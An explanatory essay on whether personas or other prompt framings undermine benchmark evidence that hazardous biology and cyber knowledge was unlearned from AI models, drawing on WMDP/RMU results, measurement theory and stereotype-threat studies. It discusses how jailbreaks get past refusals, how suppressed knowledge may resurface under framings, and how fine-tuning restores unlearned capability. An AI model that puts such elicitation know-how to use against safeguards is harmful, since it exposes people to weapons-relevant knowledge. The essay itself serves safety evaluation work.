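# Does the persona in the prompt undermine tests of whether dangerous capabilities were removed from an AI model?

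## How unlearning is tested and what a persona is

A large language model learns from vast amounts of text, and some of what it learns could help a person make a virus more dangerous or break into a computer system. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities while keeping the rest. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) traces the idea to privacy regulation, where the task was to remove particular training examples from a model without retraining it from scratch. Unlearning for safety is broader because it aims to remove a whole area of expertise.

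Suppose a developer applies unlearning to a model, and its score on a four-option test of hazardous biology falls from 64% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. Every question had the same format: a one-line heading, the question, four options and the word "Answer". The prompts did not assign the model a role, such as virologist, or identify the user, though ordinary users often do both. If such a role, or persona, changes the model's answers, the low score may hold only for that format and would not show that the knowledge is gone. No published experiment appears to have given personas to unlearned models and scored them on a hazard benchmark, so any answer has to combine separate bodies of evidence.

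### The benchmark

The percentages above are rounded from an experiment in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a public set of 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions by working through how someone might attempt an attack and what they would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

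The public question set is a proxy because publishing truly dangerous questions with answers would help attackers. The writers instead covered precursors, neighbours or components of dangerous knowledge, and removed anything experts flagged as sensitive. Li and colleagues had withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public biology set, both before and after unlearning. This is modest evidence that the proxy tracks dangerous knowledge, since it comes from one model and one unlearning method.

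Li and colleagues argue that a high WMDP score does not make a model unsafe, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. They also argue that "models with a low score on WMDP likely lack the knowledge" that a malicious user would need. Personas cast doubt on this second inference, which is still common. For example, *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November 2026) equates lower WMDP accuracy with stronger forgetting.

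A model too damaged to make sense of any question would also score about 25%. Researchers therefore test general ability as well, most often with MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (*ICCU*, 2026). In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, gradient ascent, which amounts to running training backwards on the hazardous text, brought WMDP accuracy close to guessing but also substantially lowered MMLU accuracy.

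### How RMU works

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method together with the benchmark, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), and new methods still measure themselves against it. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that encodes the token in its context. RMU works on the activations at one fairly early layer and ignores the model's final answers altogether. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

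$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_{t \in \text{hazardous}} \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2}_{\text{forget}} \; + \; \alpha \, \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_{t \in \text{harmless}} \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2}_{\text{retain}}$$

Here $M_{\text{new}}(t)$ is the activation of token $t$ in the model under training, and $M_{\text{old}}(t)$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far to push along it, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to harmless text. The forget term pushes activations on hazardous text towards a single meaningless and unusually large vector, which the later layers have trouble processing. The retain term keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. For Zephyr-7B, the researchers used the seventh layer, with $c = 6.5$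 and $\alpha = 1200$, and changed weights only in that layer and the two before it.

The hazardous text consisted of biology papers behind the WMDP questions and of passages on offensive hacking from GitHub. The harmless text came from Wikipedia. RMU never trains on the test questions themselves. Li and colleagues left chemistry alone, since they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability, and Zephyr-7B's chemistry score duly stayed at 45.8%. The other scores, in percent before and after RMU, were these:

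| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

These scores are slightly above chance. Guessing on 1,273 questions would score within about 2.4 points of 25% in 95% of cases, so guessing alone is unlikely to produce 31.2%. Part of the excess may come from harmless questions. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a hand check of 128 cybersecurity questions, of which 20 tested nothing dangerous (one asks about the command that changes a file's permissions). At that rate, a model that started at 58% and lost only the dangerous knowledge should score near 30%. For Zephyr-7B, which started at 44%, the same calculation gives 28.0%, almost exactly its score after RMU.

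That match is probably partly luck, because RMU also degrades harmless knowledge related to what it targets. Zephyr-7B fell from 65% to 45% on MMLU's computer security questions and from 52.4% to 25.9% on virology. Its overall MMLU score changed by only one point, since an average over 57 subjects can hide large drops in a few of them.

An activation depends on everything earlier in the prompt, so a sentence about a role placed before a question alters the question's activations. RMU trains on papers, repository text and encyclopedia articles, and neither of its two loss terms refers to roles or users. The method therefore doesn't guarantee whether its push on the activations still works when a role comes first, so this has to be measured. The first version of RMU came close to building a persona into the weights, because it steered activations on hazardous text towards what Li and colleagues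 called a "novice-like direction". They replaced this with a random direction after further experiments convinced them that the effect came from the size of the activations and that the particular direction did not matter.

### Two ways of scoring an answer

In this test the model never writes anything. After the word "Answer", a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and Li and colleagues take whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest. The alternative is to let the model write its reply and read the choice out of the text. Some replies will then contain no usable choice, because the model refuses or rambles. If the evaluator counts those questions as wrong, the score is a product:

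$$\text{score} = \text{answer rate} \times \text{accuracy when answering}$$

The answer rate is the share of questions with a usable answer, and accuracy when answering is the share of those answers that are correct. Take an invented model that faces 1,000 questions, declines 750 and gets 200 of the remaining 250 right. Its score is 0.25 × 0.80 = 20%, which is worse than guessing, although it was right four times out of five when it answered. Another model could answer 800 questions at random, get 200 right and arrive at the same 20%. The two have nothing in common except the score. (Nor does it follow that the first model would reach 80% on the full set, since it may have answered only the easy questions.)

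When the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, the answer rate is always 100%, so the score equals accuracy when answering. A model may put 97% of its probability on the first word of a refusal, and the comparison will still rank the letters on what remains. This is an advantage in a test of removal, because a plain refusal cannot pass for ignorance. However, the evaluator sees only one token, so the model cannot work through the question before answering. The score also does not show whether the model would have answered, refused or produced gibberish if it had written freely. When Li and colleagues attacked the unlearned Yi-34B with optimised prompts and let it write freely, it produced gibberish, but a comparison of letters would have recorded a valid choice.

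They also used a standard public testing program to fix the prompt, because language models are sensitive to how a prompt is put together. Fixing the prompt makes scores comparable across laboratories, but it also means that each score reflects only one framing.

### Personas and other framings

Framing here means everything in a prompt that can change without changing the question or its correct answer. *RA$^2$* (2026) includes an example with an accounting question: what happens to a company's closing inventory and tax bill if it changes its valuation method while prices are rising? The line above the question is "Context label: general biology" in one version and "Context label: biosecurity risk" in the other, and the correct answer is A in both.

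The same question can come with an assigned persona, which is a role the prompt gives the model, such as "You are a chartered accountant" or "You are a child of five". It can also come with a user persona, which is whatever the prompt implies about the person asking, through a statement like "I left school at twelve" or a remark that reveals what the person means to do with the answer. The wording can change without a persona, through a paraphrase, a translation or a label like the one about biosecurity. The answer format can also vary, for instance between a bare letter and a written explanation.

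These are worth keeping apart because they could affect a score in different ways. A model in the role of a child might imitate a child's mistakes, which would lower its accuracy on the questions it answers. A model that suspects the user's motives might refuse, which would lower the answer rate but not that accuracy. Real prompts mix the kinds. "I'm a virologist, so explain this as you would to a colleague" describes the user, hints at a role for the model and asks for an explanation where an answer letter might have been enough. If the score changes, nobody can tell which of these elements caused it. Each added element, even the extra length of a persona prompt, is a confound, meaning something that varies along with the factor under study and could produce the difference by itself. A benchmark would need what test theory calls measurement invariance, which means that test-takers of equal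 ability have the same distribution of scores whatever their group or testing condition.

### Removal and suppression

In the sense that matters for the developer's announcement, knowledge has been removed if no realistic method can extract it from the model's weights. It has been suppressed if it is still in the weights but does not appear in the model's answers under the conditions tested. A benchmark score alone cannot distinguish removal from suppression. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects activations while the model is running and leaves its weights unchanged. The method lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, and its MMLU score by less than one point. The cybersecurity score is closer to chance than the one RMU achieved on the same model, but the knowledge is only suppressed,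 because turning off the redirection restores the original model.

It is harder to tell whether RMU removes knowledge or hides it. RMU changes the model's weights, but in only three layers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Their own tests gave mixed evidence. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations recovered the right answers only slightly better than chance, but further training on the hacking texts restored the cybersecurity score.

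The distinction between removed and suppressed knowledge matters because unlearning was supposed to protect against prompts that get past existing safeguards. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, but people get around the refusals with specially built prompts known as jailbreaks. Li and colleagues argue that an unlearned model is safer because even a successful jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model no longer has. This is true of removed knowledge, which no prompt can bring out, with or without a persona, but suppressed knowledge can still come out if a prompt stops the suppression from working.

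### What developers use

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists both data filtering and targeted unlearning after training as ways to limit what a model knows, with a reservation about how effective such methods are. No leading developer appears to have announced unlearning as a safeguard on a model released in 2026.

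Anthropic's arrangement is the clearest contrast, because its public model keeps the dangerous knowledge behind safeguards. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the two products are one underlying model. When a user of Fable 5 raises certain risky topics, a weaker model answers instead. Mythos 5, which is for a small group of approved users, has some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic kept this design for the 5.2 versions in November, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Li and colleagues had proposed something similar in outline, but with an unlearned model for the public and the original for vetted specialists. In its September *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to synthesise a known weapon, and it described classifiers,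 programs that detect and block risky exchanges, as the protection. Anthropic can adjust such safeguards, and in August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

Other companies have reported different measures. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists refusal training, a fixed safety reminder in the prompt and filters on what users send. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data to try to keep its open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, from learning it, according to the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). The British government's AI Security Institute rates this kind of filtering among the most promising safeguards for open-weight models. Its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological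 models* (2026) explains that it often takes few resources to undo protections added later by training the model further, which counts against unlearning.

The lack of reports is weak evidence, however, because a company could be using unlearning without disclosing it. A researcher interviewed by Fortune complained that the companies disclose very little about how they prepare their models. WMDP itself is used in industry to test what a model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records a developer's system card that used the biology and chemistry questions this way. Most published evidence on models that have undergone unlearning comes from researchers working with small open models such as Zephyr-7B.

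## When a low score shows that a capability is gone

RMU cut Zephyr-7B's biology score by about half. To read that fall as lost knowledge, a developer has to assume that the score depends on what the model knows and not on how the evaluator happened to ask. The exact version of this assumption is measurement invariance, which Wicherts, Dolan and Hessen (2005), in *Stereotype Threat and Group Differences in Test Performance*, write as

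$$f(Y \mid \eta, v) = f(Y \mid \eta)$$

Here $Y$ is the score, and $\eta$ (eta) is the latent ability the test should measure, which nobody can observe directly. The variable $v$ is the test-taker's group or the condition of the test. Each $f$ is a probability distribution of scores. The one on the right-hand side covers all test-takers with ability $\eta$, and the one on the left-hand side covers only those who also share a value of $v$. If the two distributions are equal, then once a test-taker's ability is known, the group or condition does not help predict the score.

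### From people to models

Two students who are equally good at mathematics might sit the same exam, one in a quiet room and the other next to a building site. For the exam to be invariant with respect to the room, they must have the same expected score and the same scatter around it. The two rooms can still have different averages, since the better students may all have been in the quiet one. Invariance also has to hold for each variable separately, so an exam that is invariant with respect to sex may still favour students in the quiet room.

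A simple linear model of the score helps to show how invariance can fail:

$$Y = \nu_v + \lambda_v\,\eta + \varepsilon$$

The intercept $\nu_v$ is the part of the score that does not depend on ability, the slope $\lambda_v$ is the number of marks earned per unit of ability, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Suppose the drilling outside lowers every student's score by ten marks. The intercept drops, but the gap between a strong student and a weak one is as wide as in the quiet room. If the drilling instead affects only the hard questions, which weak students would have got wrong anyway, weak students might lose two marks and strong students twenty, so the slope is flatter. Wicherts and colleagues point out that a fairly able person in the bad condition can then score below a much less able person in the good one.

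For a hazard benchmark, $\eta$ is the model's hazardous knowledge and $v$ is the framing. Suppose that with a plain prompt, an original model scores 65% and a partly unlearned version scores 35%. A framing that lowers every model's score by five points would give 60% and 30%, so the difference would still be 30 points. Asking the models to play a five-year-old might instead shrink each one's lead over the 25% expected from guessing to a quarter of its size. The scores would then be 35% and 27.5%, a difference of only 7.5 points, although neither model's weights had changed.

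An evaluator can give the same questions to the same weights under two framings, and nothing carries over from one run to the next. Because the weights contain the same knowledge in both runs, a repeatable difference in score is a failure of invariance, and the evaluator can establish this without estimating $\eta$. Researchers who study people can never observe one person both with and without an exposure in the same circumstances, as Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) explain in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, so they compare groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count direct intervention on models among the advantages that machine learning has over psychology.

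### Whether a persona is a confound

Strictly speaking, the prompt usually isn't a confounder. Igelström and colleagues define confounding as occurring when the exposure and the outcome share a common cause that the researchers have not controlled. Here the exposure is unlearning and the outcome is the score. If the evaluator uses the same prompt before and after unlearning, the prompt cannot by itself explain why the score fell. It could if the developer tested the original model with a bare question and the unlearned one with an added safety reminder, since the reminder alone might lower the score. Li and colleagues avoided this by keeping the prompt the same.

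Results from a fixed prompt can still be unrepresentative, because unlearning may work better under that prompt than under others. Epidemiologists call this kind of variation effect modification. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* gives the example of an exposure that triples the rate of a disease in men but raises it by only half in women. The guidance treats effect modification as entirely different from confounding and relates it to external validity, which is whether a finding holds outside the original study. In unlearning, the prompt's framing corresponds to sex in the example, and the difference in unlearning's effect between framings is the interaction.

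The following results are invented. Scores are percentages, and the interaction is the change the persona makes to the unlearned model's score minus the change it makes to the original model's score.

| Case | Original, plain | Original, persona | Unlearned, plain | Unlearned, persona | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 66 | 27 | 27 | −1 |
| B | 65 | 66 | 27 | 45 | 17 |
| C | 65 | 83 | 27 | 45 | 0 |
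| D | 65 | 50 | 27 | 27 | 15 |

A developer who runs only the plain prompt sees the score fall from 65% to 27% in every row and would announce the same success each time. In case A, that conclusion also holds with the persona. In case B, the persona raises the original model's score by one point, to 66%, and the unlearned model's by 18 points, to 45%. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among four options, a model that knows a share $k$ of the answers scores $k + 0.25(1-k)$. On this assumption, the original model knows 55% of the answers with the persona, and the unlearned model knows 27%. The persona has brought back about half of the knowledge the developer believed was gone.

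The last two rows show that the size of the interaction doesn't measure danger. In case C the persona raises both models' scores by 18 points, as a better way of asking might. The interaction is zero, and the plain prompt gave an accurate estimate of the effect of unlearning, a fall of 38 points. But the unlearned model still reaches 45% with the persona. In case D the persona lowers the original model's score and leaves the unlearned model's score unchanged. The interaction is 15 points, even though the unlearned model never scores above 27%.

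So a fixed framing misleads about how far the score fell only if it affects the original and unlearned models differently. The certificate, however, concerns the level that remains under all the framings a realistic user might try, so the important number is the unlearned model's highest score. Whether results from the plain prompt hold under the other framings is a question of generalisation. The interaction between framing and unlearning is still worth computing because it helps explain a high remaining score. If a persona raises only the unlearned model's score, the effect of unlearning depends on the framing, as one would expect of suppression. If it raises both models' scores equally, the plain prompt may have been a poor way to elicit knowledge from either.

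### The scale and its floor

These calculations treat a percentage point as the same quantity everywhere on the scale. In *Discourse on measurement*, Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025) ask what justifies saying that a thermometer's rise from 30°F to 31°F and its fall from 45°F to 44°F are changes of equal size. Physicists took a long time to justify this for temperature, and nobody has yet done so for benchmark scores. Going from 27% to 45% may take more knowledge than going from 65% to 83%, or less. If the evaluator compares ratios instead of differences, case C does contain an interaction, because unlearning leaves 42% of the original score with the plain prompt and 54% with the persona. Igelström and colleagues note that when two factors both affect an outcome, one of them modifies the other's effect on at least one of these two scales. An evaluator who reports an interaction therefore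 has to state the scale, and should also report all four scores.

Scores also have a floor at chance level, so a framing that makes models less accurate can barely lower the score of a model already at 27%. This alone may explain the 15-point interaction in case D. *Robustness of statistical methods* describes a dispute about the opposite end of a scale, in which a replication of a psychology experiment found no difference between two groups and a critic replied that too many participants had given the maximum rating for a difference to show. Similarly, the plain benchmark cannot rank two unlearned models that both score 27%, even if one retains far more of the capability than the other.

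A rise in the score would threaten a certificate, and the floor does not prevent the score from rising. A score far below 25% would also be informative, because a model that picks wrong answers more often than chance must somehow be distinguishing them from right ones. The exception is a model that favours a letter that is rarely correct in that answer key.

### One success against many failures

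A critic can refute the certificate with a single persona like the one in case B, but the developer cannot establish it with even fifty prompts. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the definition they believe practitioners already use, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions, which include the prompting strategy. One example is enough to prove that such a set exists. Denying the ability is a claim about every set of conditions, so a failure under one set is not enough to support it. Their running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and still has that ability even if he fails in a badly lit room.

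Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. They cite GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in a security benchmark. With new supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when given several. Adding such software changes much more than the framing of a prompt, so the example doesn't indicate how large a persona effect might be, but it does show that a first low score can greatly understate what a model can do. Mahran, in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (October 2026), calls it a commonplace that tests bound capability only from below.

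A correct answer under a persona shows that a capability remains only if the model used that capability to produce it. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers correctly, but this is no evidence that it can add. A persona could mislead in the same way if a long description of a virologist happened to mention facts from the questions, which would raise the score of a model that had lost them. Harding and Sharadin propose changing the input in ways that should alter the output and in ways that should not. On a multiple-choice test, a model that knows an answer should still choose it when the evaluator moves it from A to C or rewords the question. The 45% in case B would refute a certificate only if it persisted under checks like these over many questions.

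Failures need the same scrutiny. In Harding and Sharadin's final definition, a model has an ability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". Trying here means only that the output is best explained as directed at the task. A refusal is not an attempt in this sense, and a wrong answer from a model playing a small child arguably isn't either, because the output is directed at sounding like a child. An evaluator who gets 27% from an unlearned model in that role has learned very little about its knowledge. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model behind a perfect content filter also keeps the ability, which the filter only masks.

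A negative result can still be useful evidence, and a failure after a determined search is better evidence than a failure after one prompt. Barnett and Thiergart observe that, for misuse by people, evaluators need to consider only what people can get out of a model, so in principle a team that is better at this than any attacker could rule a danger out. They doubt that current teams meet this standard, and once the weights are public an attacker can do nearly everything an evaluator can. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes how a developer might argue that a model is unable to carry out certain cyberattacks. Under this template, the developer would document the elicitation and submit it to independent review, but part of the claim that the elicitation was adequate remains an assumption.

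### Whether there is one ability to measure

Measurement invariance assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a model has some amount of knowledge $\eta$ before anyone writes a prompt. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, adopts the strict condition that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the test-taker and changes in it cause changes in the score. A score can be stable without meeting this condition. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about typical chatbot behaviour, such as caution and wordiness, and gave it to each model 30 times. The answers were highly consistent, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' behaviour was only 0.09.

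Other results support this. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk tests to 56 models. They attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to a tendency to favour one end of the scale or one labelled option, regardless of the item's content. In people the figure was 9–16%. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, tested 13 small models on combinations of five personas and rewordings that should make no difference. For a substantial share of the items, the rewordings explained more of the variation than the personas did.

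Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers cannot assume invariance even between two language models if developers have fine-tuned them to different degrees on different data. An original model and its unlearned version are such a pair, so the plain comparison of 65% with 27% already assumes that the test works the same way for both. Sühr and colleagues also consider it unsettled whether a model should count as an individual or as a population. If it is a population, each persona is a separate test-taker. In case B, 27% and 45% would then be the scores of two different members, and the question of which is the model's real score would have no answer.

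Much of this evidence comes from personality and attitude tests and applies only partly to knowledge tests. A personality item has no correct answer, so a habit of choosing the top option can look like a trait. On a hazard benchmark with a balanced answer key, the same habit pulls the score towards 25%. It cannot produce 65% on a thousand questions, so something in the original model must link those questions to their answers. The prompt can still affect accuracy, however. Lin cites differences of up to 76 percentage points between prompts that varied only in details such as spacing, punctuation or the order of the examples. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark scores differed greatly between models told to be highly conscientious and models told to be the opposite, across many wordings of the instruction.

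The objection is therefore strong against the idea that a single number can represent a model's knowledge, but a certificate doesn't need one. The developer claims that the unlearned model's score stays close to 25% under every realistic framing, and this can be true or false whether or not a single quantity underlies the scores.

The developer does have to decide whether the claim covers the bare model or the deployed system. Mahran makes this distinction, treating a prompt as one more input to the bare model but the prompt template and tools as part of the deployed system. A company that controls the whole prompt could certify only the deployed system, but it would have to test again after changing the template. A developer who publishes the weights cannot do this, because users will write their own prompts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim is really about a testing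 configuration if it omits how the evaluators elicited the capability.

Giving up $\eta$ also makes the developer's task harder. If one stable quantity of knowledge lay behind all the scores, a result under one framing would be some evidence about the others. Without such a quantity, a score of 27% under a plain prompt applies only to that prompt, and the developer needs a separate reason to expect the same score when the persona is a virologist, a worried parent or a five-year-old.

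## What experiments on human test-takers show about framing and identity

Psychologists have long studied whether people's test scores also change when the researcher describes the test differently or reminds test-takers of who they are. In 1965 a team found that Black participants did better on part of an IQ test when the researchers presented it as a test of hand-eye coordination. The best-known later work concerns stereotype threat, the risk of confirming a bad stereotype about one's group by doing badly. The first experiments found striking effects in small samples, but the largest later ones have found almost no effect.

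### The Stanford experiments

In *Stereotype Threat and the Intellectual Test Performance of African Americans*, Steele and Aronson (1995) gave 114 Black and White Stanford students half an hour of hard verbal questions, nearly all from study guides for the GRE, the American graduate admissions test. They told some students that the test would measure their verbal ability and others that it was a tool for studying how people solve problems. A third group heard the problem-solving description and was also encouraged to treat the test as a challenge. The White students had earlier averaged 632 on the verbal SAT, the university admissions test, and the Black students 592. The researchers adjusted each student's score for this earlier result, so their findings concern students with equal SAT scores.

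Black students who were told the test measured ability did worse than White students who were told the same, and worse than Black students who heard either of the other descriptions. The theory predicts that the description should affect one group more than the other, but this interaction was not statistically significant across the whole design (p = 0.19). A second experiment with 40 women, ten in each combination of race and description, did find a clear interaction. Black women who thought the test measured their ability finished 12.4 questions on average and got 39% of the questions they attempted right, while Black women given the other description finished 18.5 and got 49% right.

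Before the last experiment, Steele and Aronson had noticed that only a quarter of Black students who expected an ability test would state their race on an optional question, while everyone else did. So they told 44 new students that the test did not measure ability and varied only the last line of a short personal questionnaire, which either asked for the student's race or was missing. The averages, adjusted for SAT scores, were these:

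| Students | Questions finished | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|
| Black, race asked | 11.6 | 40% |
| Black, race not asked | 15.3 | 54% |
| White, race asked | 20.2 | 44% |
| White, race not asked | 13.0 | 52% |

Steele and Aronson emphasise the number of correct answers, which showed a strong interaction. Judging by the table, most of that interaction came from what would be called the answer rate in a model, and little came from accuracy when answering. When the questionnaire asked about race, Black students finished fewer questions and White students finished more, while accuracy was lower in both groups. None of these figures is precise, because each row covers only eleven students.

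### Two identities in one person

Shih, Pittinsky and Ambady (1999), in *Stereotype susceptibility*, studied Asian-American women, who face a positive stereotype about Asians and mathematics and a negative one about women and mathematics. Before a maths test, some of the 46 women answered questions that reminded them of their ethnicity, such as whether they spoke more than one language. Others answered questions that reminded them of their gender, such as whether they lived in mixed-sex housing, and a control group answered neutral questions. Psychologists call such reminders primes. Each woman answered only one set of questions, so the study compared different women who all had both identities, not the same woman under different primes. Scores were highest after the ethnicity questions and lowest after the gender questions. In Canada, where the stereotype about Asians and mathematics is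 weaker, the control group scored highest, although only 19 people took part.

A blunter prime had the opposite effect. In *When Positive Stereotypes Threaten Intellectual Performance*, Cheryan and Bodenhausen (2000) had 49 Asian-American women rate statements such as "Overall, my race is considered good by others". They scored 71% accuracy, compared with 83% for women who had answered questions about themselves as individuals. Cheryan and Bodenhausen attribute the drop to the pressure of other people's high expectations. That may be right, but a theory that can explain both a rise and a fall after the same identity comes to mind needs to predict which will happen. The contrast is a reason for anyone testing personas to write each one in several ways.

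Two teams later repeated the experiment of Shih and colleagues with larger samples and preregistered plans. Gibson, Losee and Vitiello (2014), in *A Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*, tested 158 Asian women at universities in the south-eastern United States and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Among the 127 women who knew both stereotypes, accuracy followed the predicted order, at 63% after the ethnicity prime, 55% in the control group and 51% after the gender prime (p = 0.02). The team had planned this second analysis in advance. However, most participants reported which stereotypes they knew only after the maths test, so the prime or the test may have influenced who was included in this subgroup.

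*A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility* (Moon and Roeder, 2014) followed the same protocol with 139 women at Berkeley, most of whom reported their knowledge of the stereotypes before the laboratory session. It found no significant difference in the full sample or among the 106 who knew both stereotypes, and the control group scored highest. Together, the two replications give weak support to the original claim, because the first succeeded only in a subgroup and the second failed in that same subgroup.

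### Bias that an average can hide

The experiments so far compared average scores. Wicherts, Dolan and Hessen treated stereotype threat as a possible failure of measurement invariance. A single total score cannot distinguish a biased test from a less able group, so they used several subtests. They first fitted a model in which one underlying ability contributes to every subtest. They then forced the slopes to be equal across all groups and conditions, then the noise, and later the intercepts. After each step, they checked whether the model still fitted the data. When it did not, they looked for the subtest and group responsible.

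In their first experiment, Wicherts and colleagues gave 295 Dutch secondary-school pupils short tests of numerical, abstract and verbal reasoning. In the threat condition, pupils first answered questions about their ethnic background and read that each subtest was an intelligence test. The threat barely changed the average scores of the 138 pupils from ethnic minorities, who scored 4.7 on the numerical test under threat and 4.9 without it. But the slope relating general ability to scores on the numerical test, the hardest of the three, was 0.04 for minority pupils under threat and 0.92 for everyone else. General ability explained about 0.1% of the variation in numerical scores among minority pupils under threat, compared with 30% among the others. The researchers suggest that the threat lowered the scores of more able pupils and slightly raised those of weaker pupils, so the average barely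 moved even though the test no longer measured what it was meant to measure.

The other two experiments found shifts in intercepts, which affect strong and weak test-takers equally. The second was a reanalysis of an American experiment on men and women taking maths tests. After women read that the test had shown gender differences, their intercept was lower than the men's on the difficult test (7.7 against 9.1) and higher on the easy one (9.7 against 7.5). Adding the scores from both tests would have hidden much of this. The third experiment gave four arithmetic subtests to 283 psychology students in Amsterdam. When the instructions said that women score lower, the women's intercept on number series, the most difficult subtest, fell to 5.9 from 7.2 in the other conditions, and the men's rose to 8.4. Under ordinary instructions, invariance held between men and women.

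These results show how a framing can damage a test without changing the average score, but they are fragile evidence about stereotype threat. The collapsed slope comes from a sample of 73 pupils. Wicherts and colleagues found the shifted parameters by repeatedly relaxing whichever constraint fitted worst and refitting the model, and they acknowledge that this makes later results depend on earlier choices. The method also couldn't distinguish stereotype threat from lower ability if threat lowered each subtest score in proportion to how strongly that subtest depends on ability. They consider this unlikely because the effects of threat usually differ between tasks, but they can't rule it out in principle.

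### Larger samples and real examinations

If asking for race on a form can lower scores, moving the question would be an easy way to make examinations fairer. Stricker and Ward (2004), in *Stereotype threat, inquiring about test takers' ethnicity and gender*, tested this in a real calculus examination that American pupils take for university credit. 897 candidates received the usual answer sheet, which asks for race and gender, and 755 received one with those questions masked. Neither this study nor a second one, on a college placement test, reproduced the strong effects found at Stanford. Danaher and Crandall (2008), in *Stereotype threat in applied settings re-examined*, objected that Stricker and Ward's standard was too strict. It required a difference to be statistically significant and also to exceed minimum sizes, including a d of 0.20, where d is the difference between two averages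 divided by the standard deviation of the scores. An effect of 0.15 would fail that standard but could still matter across a national examination.

Steele and his colleagues offered another explanation, that a real examination already makes candidates feel threatened, so a question about race adds little. If threat is present in both conditions, tests for bias should find distorted scores in both. Wicherts and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that simulated job selection with 86 Black and 86 White participants and had found no effect of threat on average scores. Invariance, the absence of such bias, mostly held in both conditions, so the explanation looks implausible there, although the sample may have been too small to reveal a subtle bias. Good, Aronson and Harder (2007) found evidence for the explanation in an advanced college mathematics course. Women there scored as well as men under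 normal instructions and outscored them when the instructions neutralised the stereotype, which is the expected result if ordinary test conditions had been lowering their scores.

Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018), in *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores*, designed their experiment to make it as likely as possible that stereotype threat would lower girls' scores. They tested 2,064 Dutch pupils, mostly aged 13 or 14, in their own classrooms, with boys present. Half read that boys and girls had performed differently on the test before, and half read that they had performed equally well. This explicit reassurance to the control group makes it harder to argue that both groups were under threat. Girls scored 9.1 under threat and 9.3 without it (d = −0.05). The data were 28 times as probable if threat made no difference as if it lowered girls' scores. The result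 did not depend on anxiety about mathematics, attachment to the subject or the difficulty of the questions. The schools were a convenience sample, since most of those first approached declined.

The most direct test is a registered replication, in which researchers fix the procedure and analysis before collecting data. In *Registered Replication Report*, Stoevenbelt, Flore and colleagues (2026) repeated a 2005 experiment by Johns, Schmader and Martens in which women did worse on a maths test when the researchers presented it as a measure of gender differences.

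| | Participants | Effect of threat on women (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 45 | −0.82 | −1.45 to −0.18 |
| Eight replications | 1,502, of whom 822 were women | −0.006 | −0.15 to 0.14 |

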